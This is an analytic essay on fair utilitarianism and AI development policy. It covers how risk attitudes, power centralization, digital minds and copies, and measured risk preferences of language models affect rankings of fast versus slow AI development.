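Advance makes everyone rich or poor together, but AI may not. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. They placed power centralization among the five most severe harms of the next five years. Even with pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, they put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% both for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment.

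Suppose four of the twenty people own the AI systems. In the good state, the owners have 32 each and the other sixteen have 2 each, so average consumption is still 8. In the bad state, everyone has 0.25. On the fair utilitarian scale, Hold is worth 11.35 and the original Advance is worth 11.00. The unequal version of Advance is worth 8.2 if the four owners are bolder people, but only 0.8 if they are cautious people.

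Each person's risk aversion and the distribution of consumption are the same in those two cases. A less risk-averse person with consumption of 32 adds 3.47 to the total, while a more risk-averse person with the same consumption adds 0.97, so the total depends heavily on who gets rich. The evaluator can work from the mix of risk attitudes in the population when a risk is shared, but otherwise she also needs to know which people gain.

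Social aversion to risk aversion applies only to common risks, so it does not cover futures in which only some people are ruined. Fleurbaey and Zuber's formula nevertheless counts a cautious person's ruin as a greater loss than a bolder person's, whether or not anyone else is ruined.

### Attitudes that change with the policy

In Fleurbaey and Zuber's framework, a person whose attitude to risk changes counts as a different person. For example, a child who might grow up either bold or cautious counts as two possible people. So even people who are already alive can fail the check on who exists if a policy changes their attitude to risk.

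Suppose fast development frightens the seven bolder people so much that they become cautious. Their consumption in each state is the same as before, but the total for Advance falls from 11.0 to 2.0. The seven can't settle whether this is a real loss, because they prefer Advance before the change and Hold after it. The Pareto principle gives no guidance, because it treats the seven as different people before and after the change.

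### What supports the answer when the axioms are silent

The formula still ranks fast and slow development after these checks fail, because Fleurbaey and Zuber use the axioms only to find the value of each outcome and then rank the options by social expected utility.

The critical level connects the weighted sums for different populations. If everyone consumes 1, the evaluator can replace twenty people with thirty entirely different people, one step at a time, without changing the value. This puts every population on the same scale, so expected utility can rank any gamble over them.

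So the ranking of fast and slow development depends on assuming that society can rank every pair of prospects and that it maximises expected utility. Someone who doubts that two different future populations can always be ranked can accept Pareto wherever it applies and still reject this ranking of fast and slow development.

Gustafsson and colleagues' variable-population theorem derives both of these assumptions about gambles from weaker ones, which makes the ranking harder to reject. But the theorem applies the same function φ to everyone's well-being, so it doesn't support counting a well-being level of 8 for less when the person is cautious than when the person is bolder, unless the evaluator has already built that difference into her measure of well-being.

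None of this helps with disagreement about probabilities. The formula needs one probability for each state, and its total depends on which probabilities the evaluator enters.

### Digital minds

Fast development might create AI systems that have welfare, though nobody knows whether any AI system can. The following calculation assumes that some can. It uses Fleurbaey and Zuber's formula, which they don't apply to AI systems themselves.

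When the critical level is 1, a mind's contribution to the total follows the utility function in Growiec and Prettner's model, where R is relative risk aversion. A negative R describes someone who enjoys risk.

| Relative risk aversion | Value at 8 | Value at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31.5 | −0.47 |
| 0 | 7 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 2.08 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 0.875 | −3 |

A risk-neutral mind with a consumption of 8 counts as much as eight minds with the same consumption and a relative risk aversion of 2. The rule favours creating risk-neutral minds over risk-averse ones, and it favours risk-loving minds even more strongly. It covers risk-loving minds because Fleurbaey and Zuber prove their variable-population theorem without assuming that everyone dislikes risk. This ranking holds even if no mind ever faces a gamble. The rule would also favour replacing one of the risk-averse minds at 8 with a risk-neutral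 mind at 1.9.

Fleurbaey and Zuber defend this pattern for humans by treating risk aversion as a burden. That defence is weaker when a designer chooses a mind's attitude to risk. A company that builds a risk-neutral mind instead of a cautious one hasn't relieved anybody of a burden, because the cautious mind never existed.

The rule would also give digital minds most of the resources. Suppose one risk-neutral mind joins the twenty humans, and the evaluator has 168 units of consumption to divide, an average of 8 each. The mind always gains 1 unit of utility from 1 unit of consumption, while humans above the critical level gain less. The best division therefore gives every human exactly 1 and the mind 148. If the mind instead enjoys risk, with an R of −1, each extra unit of consumption adds more utility than the last, and the best division leaves the bolder humans with less than 1% of subsistence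 and the cautious ones with about 8%. Fleurbaey and Zuber's guarantee that nobody falls below the poverty line in a rich society holds only if nobody enjoys risk.

Copying can create enough minds to outweigh a high risk of ruin. Suppose Advance has a 99% chance of ruining all twenty humans, but if it succeeds, it also creates risk-neutral minds with a welfare of 8 each. Then 848 copies are enough for Advance to rank above Hold. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 1% chance that such minds have welfare, it takes about 85,000 copies, which might be no harder to make than 848.

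This works only if each copy brings its own resources. If copies have to share a fixed total, the rule would favor replacing many risk-neutral minds with a single very rich one. With a total of 160, one risk-neutral mind with all of it is worth 159, while twenty with 8 each are worth 140. Among minds with a relative risk aversion of 2, the best number is eighty, with 2 each.

The evaluator also has to decide how to count copies. If two identical programs run the same computation, it isn't clear whether the table should have one column of welfare or two. If a mind runs once under Hold and twice under Advance, the framework doesn't determine which copy is the original, so the evaluator can't tell whether anyone exists in the same states under both. Exact copies also cause a smaller problem for the proof, because one of its conditions requires people's utility functions to differ at least slightly.

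Humans and digital minds have no common measure of consumption. Fleurbaey and Zuber say the single good in their model could be an index of everything that matters to a person, provided the index agrees with that person's preferences over goods and moving some of it from rich to poor is morally attractive. Food, housing and processor time don't obviously fit into one index.

The choice of consumption index changes the result even for a single mind whose preferences over processors stay the same. Suppose a mind has 64 processors, needs 1 to reach the critical level, and is risk neutral about how many it gets. If consumption is the number of processors, the mind counts for 63. If consumption is the square root of that number, the mind seems risk seeking and counts for 31.5. If consumption is the square of that number, the mind seems risk averse and counts for 126.

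### How language models choose

Current language models give some idea of how a designer's decisions could shape risk attitudes, though their choices aren't evidence that they have welfare.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in average return and risk. Every model was risk averse, but the degree varied between AI companies. The models ranked investments consistently and almost always preferred a higher return at the same risk. However, reordering the options or adding a third investment that was worse in every way could change how strongly a model favoured an option.

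Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned an open model, adjusting its internal weights until its choices closely matched a risk attitude they had picked in advance. For an evaluator using fair utilitarianism, such fine-tuning would be an easy way to raise calculated total welfare without giving any mind more consumption.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that many recent models are close to risk neutral. In one test, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. The sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model would have an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5. The estimate was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could explain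 their reasoning or see all the options together, which fits this explanation. The same explanation may account for some of the difference from Buchanan and Foster's results, since they required models to answer immediately with a single output token.

Claude Opus 5 is an exception, with a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when the tokens were for itself, 7.98 when they were for a human and 9.48 when they were for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in all three cases. An evaluator therefore can't infer a model's own attitude to risk from the choices it makes on behalf of users.

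The stakes also affect measured risk aversion. For a gamble with an average payoff of $10, Opus 5 accepted a sure amount about 5% lower, and for one averaging $10 million it accepted about 15% lower. If the payoff were all the model had, these discounts would correspond to a relative risk aversion of about 0.4 and 1.1. At a consumption of 8, the formula gives the same model a value of 4.1 using the low-stakes figure and 1.9 using the high-stakes one. Mikaelson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models have coherent utility functions, so neither figure deserves much trust. They also tested only gambles with even odds, which provide little evidence about attitudes to unlikely disasters.

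Some developers may prefer to have models estimate what people want. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking two ChatGPT models to predict the lottery choices of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing from their demographic details. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people had made, and their predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English. An evaluator who relied on such predictions would overestimate a population's risk aversion.

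### Limiting Pareto to people alive now

One repair is to consider only the living when determining whether Pareto applies, much as Gustafsson and colleagues' axiom requires improvements only for people certain to exist. The evaluator must then specify how to judge policies that also affect the unborn.

The repaired principle never ranks fast against slow development if she requires the prospects of the unborn to be the same under both policies. Without that requirement, the living can overrule everyone else, and future people's interests affect the decision only when the living disagree or are indifferent. Suppose twenty cautious people are alive, 180 cautious people may be born later, and the critical level is 0.1. The living accept Advance if the risk of extinction is below 9.7%, but the total for all 200 is higher under Advance only if the risk is below about 4%. At a risk of 7%, the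 repaired principle therefore requires Advance even though the total is lower.

The group of living people also changes constantly. A policy could pass with unanimous support this year and no longer have it next year because more people have been born, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Treating each possible life as a separate person

Because Asheim and Zuber separate possible lives in this way, they don't need to decide who is the same person in different states. In their approach, one mind that is certain to exist is exactly as good as two minds at the same level of wellbeing that each have a 50% chance of existing, so there is no need to decide which copy is the original.

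The rank-discounted rule also limits the value of copying, so no number of well-off copies could outweigh a large enough loss. With logarithmic utility, a critical level of 1 and a δ of 0.2, twenty lives at welfare level 8 are worth 10.2 and a million are worth 10.4.

But the evaluator loses the information about risk attitudes that fair utilitarianism was meant to respect. In a large population, she also gives almost no weight to anyone but the worst off. With δ at 0.2, the worst fifty lives carry more than 99.99% of the total weight, however large the population is. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that if the expected number of future generations grows without limit, the weight on everyone above the lowest level of long-run well-being becomes negligible.

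The rule can also make a planner abandon her own plans. Suppose one person has already lived at a wellbeing level of 4, and the planner can give two people who will be born later either 2 and 8 or 2.85 and 5. The second plan is better if she counts the dead person, whose place in the ranking reduces the weight of the best-off life, but the first is better if she doesn't. Under risk, whether she counts people in states that never occurred can change her choice in the same way. Asheim and Zuber suggest that a planner could keep counting the dead and the unrealised states, which takes a great deal of information, or choose today's policy by anticipating how later planners will depart from it.

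### Reporting several sets of probabilities

A third repair is to leave the disagreement about probabilities in place and show what follows from each estimate. The next table does this for Advance, assuming that Hold is safe and that extinction is as bad for the living as a whole life at 0.25. The two middle columns use a critical level of 1.

| Risk of extinction | Cautious people alive now | Mixed twenty alive now | Mixed twenty not yet born | The same, with a critical level of 0.1 |
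|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (forecasting tournament) | Advance | Advance | Advance | Advance |
| 5% (2023 survey, median) | Advance | Advance | Advance | Advance |
| 10% (2024 survey, median) | Hold | Advance | Advance | Advance |
| 18% (2024 survey, mean) | Hold | Advance | Advance | Advance |
| 50% (Irving) | Hold | Hold | Advance | Hold |
| 70% (Williams) | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |

The consumption figures are invented, so the table can't be used to decide how fast a government should develop AI. It does separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The choices are the same at 3% and 5%, so those two forecasters needn't resolve their dispute. At 50%, the choice for the unborn depends on the critical level, so better forecasting wouldn't settle it.

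The evaluator still has to choose which probabilities to include in the table. If she includes every estimate from 3% to 70% and requires a policy to be better under all of them, she can't choose between Hold and Advance for any of the four groups. Averaging the estimates would give her an answer, but she would again be relying on one probability that many people reject.

She can still rank some policies. Suppose a safety programme would halve the risk of extinction under Advance and reduce consumption after success from 8 to 7.5. For the mixed twenty alive now, the programme raises the total whenever the original risk is above 1.5%. For the unborn, the threshold is 4.2% if the critical level is 1 and 2.1% if the critical level is 0.1. Everyone in the table who puts the risk at 5% or more should therefore support the programme for all four groups, even if they disagree about whether to go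 ahead with Advance.
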